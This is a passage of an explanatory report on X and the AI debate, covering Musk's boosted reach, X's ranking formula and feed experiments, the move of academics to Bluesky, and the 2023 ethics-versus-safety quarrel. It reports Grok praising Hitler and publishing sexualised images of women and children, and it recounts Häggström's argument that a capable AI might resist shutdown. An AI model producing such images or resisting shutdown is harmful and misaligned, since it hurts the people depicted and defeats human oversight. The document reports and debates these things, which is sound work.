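In a second study, Graham and Andrejevic compared Musk's figures from January to October of the 2024 election campaign with those of prominent political accounts on both sides, including Donald Trump Jr, Tucker Carlson, Kamala Harris and Bernie Sanders. They looked for an abrupt change in Musk's numbers and found one around 13 July, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. After that, views of his posts rose by 138 percent and retweets by 238 percent. The other accounts gained too, so the researchers subtracted the general rise,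 which left Musk with about 6.4 million extra views, according to Tech Policy Press.

This result is harder to interpret because a gunman shot at Trump on 13 July, and Musk endorsed Trump within the hour. Subtracting the general rise accounts for the public's increased attention to politics, but not for any increased attention to Musk in particular, so either the news or a change to the algorithm could have produced the jump. Neither study separated Musk's posts about AI from the rest, though a boost to his whole account would also have boosted his remarks about OpenAI and Anthropic.

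### Grok as evidence in the safety argument

xAI released Grok in November 2023 and advertised it as less squeamish than its competitors. It has an account on X, and anyone can ask it a question in a public reply, so its failures happen in front of an audience.

On 8 July 2025, days after xAI had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, Grok began praising Adolf Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and making insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and apologised, blaming a change to the system around the model that it said had led Grok to echo the extremist views of users it was replying to. On 9 July xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, without the safety-test report that its main competitors usually publish. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless".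 Both worked for competitors, but xAI did not publish a safety report until the following month.

The second scandal did more harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, users posted photographs of women and children with a short instruction to undress them, and Grok published the altered images on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that 23,000 of the images sexualised children. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. By Vergnolle's account, none of X's three reports had mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

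Regulators moved quickly at first:

- **Britain.** Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January, with the power to fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Three days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Reuters later reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images, even when users said that the person had not consented. In February Ofcom concluded that xAI itself fell outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which left X as the target. By October the case had reached the stage at which Ofcom decides whether X broke the law.
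- **France.** Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February in an investigation that also covered Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of far-right posts, as Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).
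- **The European Union.** The Commission opened its own investigation in January, and it was still unfinished in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.
- **The United States.** Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X in November. They allege that the companies chose weak safeguards to attract users, and that Grok's instructions told it to "assume good faith" and not to take the word "girl" as a sign that someone was under age. Le Fil IA adds a further allegation, that xAI's reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material were so incomplete that it could not act on 90 percent of them.

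AI ethics researchers can cite the images as the kind of harm they have long described, done to real people by a product already on sale. Safety advocates can point to the July 2025 incident, when a company whose owner warns of human extinction changed a few instructions and did not foresee the result. Both incidents are mainly evidence about how much care a company took under competitive pressure, and the two camps have little reason to disagree about that. Neither shows that a far more capable system would escape control.

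### Who left, and who stayed

Researchers began looking for alternatives to Twitter as soon as Musk took over. Mastodon gained more than 100,000 users within days. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist with 163,000 Twitter followers, said he was "hedging my bets with a Mastodon account" in a November 2022 report reposted by Awesome Capital (2022). *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) found that about 80 percent of scholars who had tried Mastodon early were still active on Twitter, and 40 percent were fairly active on both.

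Bluesky, which works much as Twitter used to, did better. It had three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 and 25.9 million by December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) took 276,431 academics with Twitter accounts and trained software to find them on Bluesky. By December 2024, 18 percent of these academics had joined, as had 27 percent of those who had used Twitter that year. The largest wave followed the US election in November.

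The rate was 31 percent in the arts and humanities and 27 percent in the social sciences, but only 16 percent in engineering and computer science. Yet among the topics the study tested, posting about AI was one of the three strongest predictors of joining Bluesky, even after controlling for field and how much people tweeted. This fits the common impression that critics of AI moved and the people who build it stayed, but does not establish it, because the study recorded whether people posted about AI, not what they thought of it, and did not count AI ethics researchers separately. The best-known individual case is Timnit Gebru, who announced in March 2025 that she wanted to leave Twitter and could be found on Mastodon and Bluesky, according to Blockchain News' *Timnit Gebru Expresses Desire to Transition from Twitter to Alternative Platforms*.

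Most academics who joined Bluesky kept their X accounts. By early 2025 about 19 percent had deleted them, compared with 12 percent of academics who had not joined. Those who joined were less likely to have stopped posting on X, probably because they had been more active users to begin with. Times Higher Education's *X’s dominance ‘over’ as Bluesky becomes new hub for research* reported that in March 2025, for the first time, more posts on Bluesky than on X linked to research published that year, although X still had far more posts about research overall.

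Besides habit, people stayed on X because the heads of the AI companies, many of their staff and a growing number of officials post there. Safety advocates who want to change those people's minds have to post where they will be read. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) quotes a Reuters Institute figure that rival networks each reached 2 percent of people or fewer for news worldwide. Even the Fortune columnist who was glad to have left thought no rival offered the range of political opinion that Twitter once had.

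Some AI researchers also found Bluesky hostile. In November 2024 an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released a collection of one million Bluesky posts for machine-learning research. After an outcry he withdrew it and apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent", 404 Media reported. Other Hugging Face staff, who had no part in it, were put on shared lists that let users block people associated with AI. In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Yan thought the dataset was well meant and saw the reaction as the beginning of a wider revolt against AI.

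## What experiments show about the posts X promotes

Most people on X read the AI debate through a feed ordered by software. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that 76 percent of the active American users they recruited in 2023 were using the For You feed, the default. How X scores posts about AI largely determines which ones these users see.

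### The ranking formula

X's software scores a post separately for each reader. It multiplies the predicted probability of each action, such as a like or a reply, by a number called a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the probability of one action, and each w is that action's weight. A machine-learning model estimates the probabilities from users' past behavior, and the company chooses the weights. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

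In the spring of 2023, Twitter published the weights in its ranking formula, in a file separate from the rest of the code because it adjusted them so often. Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published its formula before. Twitter had already changed the file once by then.

A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that reproduces the March 2023 figures, which matches the 27-to-1 ratio already mentioned. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, put a reply at 27 retweets, but a retweet counted for two likes, so a reply was worth 13.5 retweets. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75.

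Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* listed weights of −74 for negative feedback, such as asking to see a post less often, and −369 for reporting a post.

Suppose two posts about the same safety test compete for a place in one reader's feed. One is a researcher's careful summary with caveats, and the other is a quote post that ridicules the researcher as a doomer. The table below uses Twitter's weights but invented probabilities.

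| Predicted action | Weight | Careful post: probability | Adds | Hostile quote post: probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.3% | −0.222 |
| **Score** | | | **0.131** | | **0.368** |

The hostile post scores much higher, although this reader is less likely to like it and three times as likely to reject it. Its advantage comes entirely from replies, and the formula gives an insulting reply the same weight as a thoughtful one.

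The penalty for negative feedback can put the hostile post below the careful one. If the chance of negative feedback on the hostile post rises from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, the deduction grows to 0.518 and the score drops to 0.072. The two posts score the same when that chance is about 0.62 percent. Reports carry a larger penalty. With negative feedback still at 0.3 percent, a 0.1 percent chance of a report would deduct another 0.369 and reduce the hostile post's score to about zero.

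Under the 2023 formula, the researcher could also win by answering replies. A 0.4 percent chance that the reader will reply and the researcher will engage with the reply adds 0.3, which lifts the careful post to 0.431. But the penalty held back hostile posts only if the people who disliked them tended to ask for fewer of them. If those people tended to write angry replies instead, they pushed the posts up.

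According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, clicking "not interested" on a tweet cut the ranking scores of all its author's tweets to a fifth of their previous level for the reader who clicked. The reduction wore off gradually over 140 days and didn't affect other people's feeds.

### What changed with Grok

In January 2026 X released the code of a ranking system based on Grok. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the clues that programmers had chosen for the older system to use. The new model, Phoenix, predicts what a reader is likely to do from that reader's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, a post's score is still a weighted combination of predicted actions.

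In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, researcher Gregor Wiedemann called the Grok-based code less transparent than one might assume. He said earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas a Grok model now selects the posts. If that model has learned a bias from its training data, reading the code will not reveal it.

X disclosed much more on 13 August 2026, including its working weights, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). X also released its filtering code and began offering users a file that lists any labels it has put on their accounts or posts. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that outsiders could run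 some of the systems themselves.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the August code, counted about sixty predictions for each post. A like still had a weight of 0.5, but the weight of a reply was down to 5. A report had a weight of −234. A "not interested" click had a weight of −43.2, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code. With these weights, the hostile post in the example still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.237 to 0.044, and a 0.4 percent chance of a "not interested" click is enough to erase that lead. This assumes that the two posts score the same on everything else in the new formula.

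The weights in the formula multiply the chance that one particular reader will take an action, and the formula doesn't count what other readers have already done. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that many people misread this after the release, when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have any effect because their probabilities are so small. Each report therefore doesn't lower a post's score by a fixed amount, though mass reporting could still hurt the post through moderation or by changing what the model learns.

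The August formula also raises a post's score according to how long a reader is predicted to look at it. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased to find no term for pausing over a tweet while scrolling, because it would promote "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". Now each predicted second adds 0.004 to the score, so 25 seconds add as much as a 20 percent chance of a like. This could help long, careful posts as well as public arguments.

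X has kept changing the system. In October Musk announced two changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. According to Mick, by December a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72. X had also begun labelling posts that fish for replies. X says these posts get no credit for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force. Another label applies to insults aimed at people, and X keeps posts with that label out of the For You feeds of anyone who doesn't follow the author. This could stop the hostile quote post in the example from reaching strangers, unless its ridicule was too subtle to be labelled.

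Outsiders cannot verify that X runs exactly the code it publishes. They also cannot tell from the weights alone which kinds of post rank highest, because that also depends on how people behave. Researchers have to look at real feeds to find out.

### Anger, and what readers say they want

Early studies of which posts people shared found that posts tended to get more engagement if they used moral and emotional language (Brady and colleagues, 2017) or expressed hostility towards political opponents (Rathje and colleagues, 2021). Attempts to replicate such findings had mixed results, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues. The early studies also did not account for whom people followed. Someone who enjoys angry posts may follow angry accounts, so an angry post could spread widely without help from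 the ranking algorithm.

To separate the two, Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person at the same moment. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shuffled together. Many took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

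The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the time-ordered one, in standard deviations. One standard deviation is the typical spread across participants' time-ordered feeds.

| What participants judged | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
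| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets: political tweets only | −0.18 |

If anger in the time-ordered feeds followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.47 standard deviations would make an average feed angrier than about 68 percent of them. The difference in authors' anger was larger among political tweets alone, at 0.75 standard deviations.

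Ranking made readers slightly happier as well as angrier, and overall they liked the tweets it picked a little more than those in the time-ordered feed. But they liked its political tweets less than the time-ordered feed's. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with a ranked feed, so a feed can hold people's attention with political posts they would rather not see.

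Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, and the resulting feed had less anger and less out-group animosity. Nearly all the reduction in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and they judged twenty tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling. The study also ran during the days in February when Twitter appears to have boosted Musk's tweets, so those two weeks may not have been typical. The results were similar when GPT-4, an AI model, judged the tweets instead of the participants. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on AI safety, funded the study, but the researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

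### Opinions and dislike

Milli's participants said how they felt immediately after reading each tweet. To find out whether the feed changes people over a longer period, Gauthier and colleagues paid American users to stay on one feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned people to For You or the time-ordered Following feed, regardless of which they had used before, so the study tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

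Switching on the For You feed moved people's opinions to the right. Among roughly 1,200 people who had been using the time-ordered feed, those who switched to For You were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Most of it came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

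Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Among about 3,760 people who had been using For You, those who switched to the chronological feed gave much the same answers as those who did not.

The researchers' explanation is that For You changed which accounts people followed. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common there than in the time-ordered feed, and liberal posts 3 percent more common. Posts by political activists were 27 percent more common, and those by news organisations 58 percent less common. People new to For You began following conservative activists, and they would still be following them if they later changed feeds. By the end of the experiment, even the time-ordered feeds of people who had switched to For You contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the time-ordered feed. Longtime For You users had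 presumably chosen whom to follow years earlier, so they still saw many of the same accounts after changing feeds.

Another possible explanation is that the two groups already differed before the experiment. People who had been using the time-ordered feed by choice were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the results held, but the groups might also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they like to control what they read.

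Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarization. The researchers combined affective polarization and party loyalty into one measure, and switching the algorithm on changed that measure by −0.004 standard deviations, which is close to zero. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election had also found no effect on polarization from turning the algorithm off.

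Yet changing how many hostile posts people saw did affect how they felt about the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2024, without the company's help (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Their 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that could rearrange the For You feed as it loaded. An AI model checked each political post for eight traits, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these traits, about one in ten, counted as hostile.

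The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day study. It then moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, so they saw 91 percent fewer than a comparison group did. For others, it added hostile posts that matched their own politics, which raised their exposure by 23 percent. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds stayed in X's order.

Before and after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with three years or more of the long-term trend in American partisan feeling. But the estimates were very uncertain, and the warming effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.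 Nobody checked whether the changes lasted beyond the following day. While using the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger, out of 100, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more, but these differences had faded by the final survey.

Participants reposted and liked posts, and visited the site, about as often whether they saw more hostile posts or fewer. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. X's ranking may therefore promote some hostile posts because political posts in general draw engagement, not because those posts are hostile.

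The three experiments tested different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether X makes people dislike their opponents. Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to individual tweets, which can irritate people briefly without changing their lasting opinion of the other party. Gauthier and colleagues measured lasting feelings, but switching feeds changes many things at once. The For You feed showed people more activists and more entertainment, and it may have changed the amount of hostility much less than Piccardi's extension, which removed nine tenths of the hostile posts. Piccardi's experiment also ran in the summer of an election year, and participants qualified only if their feeds contained a certain amount of politics.

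Gauthier's participants changed their opinions without coming to dislike the other party more. These results are consistent, because a person can read many posts about immigration and start to think the issue more urgent without feeling any differently about Democrats.

### Applying the results to posts about AI

All three experiments were about American party politics, so applying their findings to the AI debate is an inference, and it is safer for some findings than for others.

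The finding about anger probably applies best to the AI debate. Milli's participants rated the emotions in every tweet, political or not, and the ranking formula works the same way for a post about AI as for one about immigration. The finding about out-group animosity is harder to apply because participants answered questions about hostility only for tweets they had marked as political and as leaning left or right. A tweet in which an accelerationist called safety advocates a cult would have counted as containing no out-group animosity if the reader saw nothing left-wing or right-wing in it.

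Little can be inferred about the AI debate from the rightward shift that Gauthier and colleagues found, because the camps in that debate do not line up with political parties. How the shift came about may be more relevant. Someone who opens X to read about a new AI model and follows a few loud accounts from the For You feed will keep seeing them after switching feeds. And if the feed treats AI news as it treated political news in 2023, readers will often see a campaigner's comment on a test result before a journalist's report of it.

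It is hardest to guess whether hostile posts about AI make the camps dislike each other more. Most of Piccardi's participants had probably thought of themselves as Democrats or Republicans for years, but many people who read about AI on X belong to no camp. That might make them care less about an attack on "doomers", or it might make them easier to sway because they have not yet formed a view of the people under attack.

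X has also replaced its ranking model and changed the weights since these experiments, so even their findings about politics may be out of date. But Piccardi and colleagues' method would work for the AI debate. Researchers would need a browser extension, a model to detect attacks on safety advocates or accelerationists, and a survey of how warmly people feel towards each camp.

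## 2023: open letters and the dispute between AI ethics researchers and safety advocates

AI ethics researchers and safety advocates disliked each other before either group was widely known. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, said in a talk that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) opens *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* with this remark and calls it exaggerated but uncomfortably close to the truth. Two open letters in the spring of 2023 brought the quarrel to a much larger audience.

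### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking companies to stop training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose the pause if companies refused. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). The letter did not define "powerful" or explain how anyone would check that companies had stopped. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that pranksters had signed as Yann LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, and that the institute had begun verifying new names.

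The letter mentioned misinformation and lost jobs, but its most memorable lines were about losing control. One, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), reads, "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" The letter also cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

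Emily Bender, one of its authors, objected on Twitter. She and her colleagues had warned against rushing to build ever larger models, but in her view the dangers were concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the natural world and to the supply of reliable information. They had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" Arvind Narayanan tweeted that the letter would probably "benefit the companies that it is supposed to regulate, and not society". Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, opposed the letter in defense of AI development. He called a pause "a terrible idea" because AI was already helping people in schools and hospitals.

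On 31 March Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied jointly to the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as systems for marking synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. A summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*), says that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations", and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

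The four also called longtermism a dangerous ideology (*Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*). Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a major moral priority. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The two sides agreed more about policy than about why it was needed. The pause letter also called for new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm caused by AI, and the ethics researchers wanted companies to answer for what their systems did. But the argument on Twitter was mostly about the letter's warning of nonhuman minds.

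### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

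The statement was only one sentence long, which made it easy to post, ridicule and sign, since it left out everything the signatories disagreed about, including what to do. Bender tweeted that people should worry about the "real harms" that corporations do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films (Fortune, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). Joanna Bryson, who also works on AI ethics, called the statement "openly regulatory interference".

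Sasha Luccioni, a climate researcher at Hugging Face, tweeted charts of Google's emissions. She told Vice, in *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, that it was misleading to put a "very hypothetical" danger on the same level as pandemics and climate change, which were already hurting millions of people. The statement on extinction risk compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention climate change.

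A longer reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that a "rogue human" using AI could do much of what people feared from a rogue machine, and sooner. It added that the industry leaders who had signed were best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The ethics researchers' most common complaint was that talk of extinction diverted attention and money from harms that AI was already causing. Ethics work had little money to spare. On the day that newspapers covered the pause letter, Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that both companies had reduced their ethics staff. The letter was too recent to have caused those cuts, though, and the complaint needs evidence that concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms.

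Safety advocates replied that attention is not a fixed quantity. Häggström writes that if the public's total concern about AI is fixed, more concern about safety leaves less for ethics. But he adds that fear of extinction might make people take AI's effects more seriously in general, and that this might increase concern about ethics overall.

Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, found that most of the signs of attention and funding for AI ethics examined in the piece rose over the rest of the year after the two letters. That counts against a large diversion of attention or funding from ethics, but ChatGPT was drawing attention to AI in general at the time, and ethics might have gained even more without the letters. According to Häggström, Friedrich found in an experiment the same year that people who first read about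 AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems.

Hoes and Gilardi later ran the largest test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The three online experiments had 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

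The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment to measure it | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

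Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some would seem true by luck. After that correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 is the only result in the table that supports the ethics researchers, since people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

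These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers stop worrying about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about grants, newspaper space or legislators' time, which were a large part of the complaint. The experiments also did not test whether stories about present harms reduce concern about extinction.

When the paper came out in April 2025, Hoes wrote on X that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay from the safety side, called the phrase "beyond obnoxious" and the finding "rather definitive". Narayanan posted that the paper was "a good opportunity for me to explicitly admit that I was wrong" about distraction, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think the distraction argument held for lobbying either. He thought the two camps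 had often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite being unwilling to work together.

Another lesson, according to the essay, was that ethics concerns had given the word "safety" a bad name in the Trump administration, which made it hard to get a hearing for warnings about extinction. By its account, officials were willing to discuss these warnings once someone had the chance to explain them. This resembles the diversion argument, except that here ethics concerns are blamed for drawing attention away from extinction risk. The essay included no measurements to support the claim.

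Other subjects may alarm people more than extinction does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern. They argue that campaigns built on extinction have not produced lasting public action. If they are right, safety advocates have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

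### Does it help the companies?

The second complaint, which Nature's editorial also made, was that warnings of extinction make the companies that issue them look impressive. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, add that such warnings can help with recruitment and shape regulation. Companies can call for strict rules on future systems while their present ones escape scrutiny over copyright, surveillance and pay. Rules that are expensive to follow hurt small competitors most.

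The argument fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. Altman and Hassabis signed the statement, which committed them to nothing. The pause letter asked companies to stop their most ambitious work and said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, so it seems unlikely that it was meant to advertise them. Still, as Narayanan suggested in his tweet, a letter can make a product sound impressive even if that isn't the intent.

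Safety advocates also reply that a danger can be real even if someone profits from talking about it. Meredith Whittaker has called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström accepts that the money should go elsewhere if she is right, but he thinks she is wrong. Evolution produced human intelligence, so he sees no reason why engineers could not eventually build something more intelligent. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and acquires resources, so a very capable AI whose goals differed from ours might resist being switched off. He concedes that nobody has proved this, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore.

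Bristow and colleagues consider this disagreement one of the main roots of the conflict. Most people on the ethics side regard an uncontrollable AI as a negligible risk for the foreseeable future, if not an impossibility. On that view, a chief executive who warns about one must be either confused or trying to promote a product. Some ethics researchers would be satisfied if safety advocates conceded only that talk of extinction helps technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Häggström partly concedes this when he says that the heads of the three leading laboratories pay "at least lip service" to safety but race ahead anyway.

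### TESCREAL

The third complaint was about where the fear of extinction comes from. Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once been close to effective altruism, coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of related movements:

- **Transhumanism**, the use of technology to improve human bodies and minds.
- **Extropianism**, an optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that machine intelligence will transform everything quite suddenly.
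- **Cosmism**, a vision of spreading through space and remaking it.
- **Rationalism**, here the community around the forum LessWrong, which tries to reason more accurately.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism**.

Gebru and Torres made the case at length in a 2024 paper that traces these movements to eugenics and other discredited ideas. Critics had already made that connection during the dispute over the pause letter, according to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*.

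Torres uses the acronym to argue that safety advocates and accelerationists, who appear to want opposite things, come from the same tradition and both hope for superintelligence in the end. This bears on whom to trust, because on this view safety advocates who call for a slowdown would rejoin the race as soon as they thought the machines were under control. Torres also regards superintelligence itself as a Western, colonial project, and so would object to it even if it were perfectly controlled.

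Häggström found this absurd until he read Torres's recent work. He now agrees that many safety advocates come from these movements and that, until about 2022, they hardly dared to talk about slowing AI down. But he considers the acronym a way of blaming advocates for the movements they came from. He argues that people can object to being killed by a machine within a few years without a theory about trillions of future people, and he now advises other safety advocates to leave longtermism out of public arguments.

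Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of misquoting Hinton. Hinton had said he considered the threat from superhuman AI more serious than bias and discrimination, but added that bias and discrimination were already happening and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström says their paper left out this addition, which makes Hinton sound indifferent to present harms.

Bristow and colleagues note that even critics of TESCREAL are unsure how many AI developers believe in it. They suggest separating the general aim of making AI safe, which nearly everyone shares, from particular visions of what safe AI is for. Someone can find the vision of digital people among the stars repellent and still want to know whether a model will deceive its operators. An idea's origins are a fair reason to examine it more carefully, especially when its supporters ask for money or power, but they cannot settle whether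 AI is dangerous.

### Did the hostility run one way?

After the extinction statement, some safety advocates said that the hostility on Twitter came mostly from the ethics side. Häggström had expected to describe a symmetrical feud, but when he read what each side had published, he found that calls for the other to withdraw from the debate came "overwhelmingly" from ethics researchers, while the safety advocates he knew hardly ever complained about work on bias or privacy.

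There are also examples from safety advocates. A comment under *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining about "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone". Bristow and colleagues report that safety advocates dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues" and gloated about their own press coverage. Bristow's team withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot trace the source of "pet issues".

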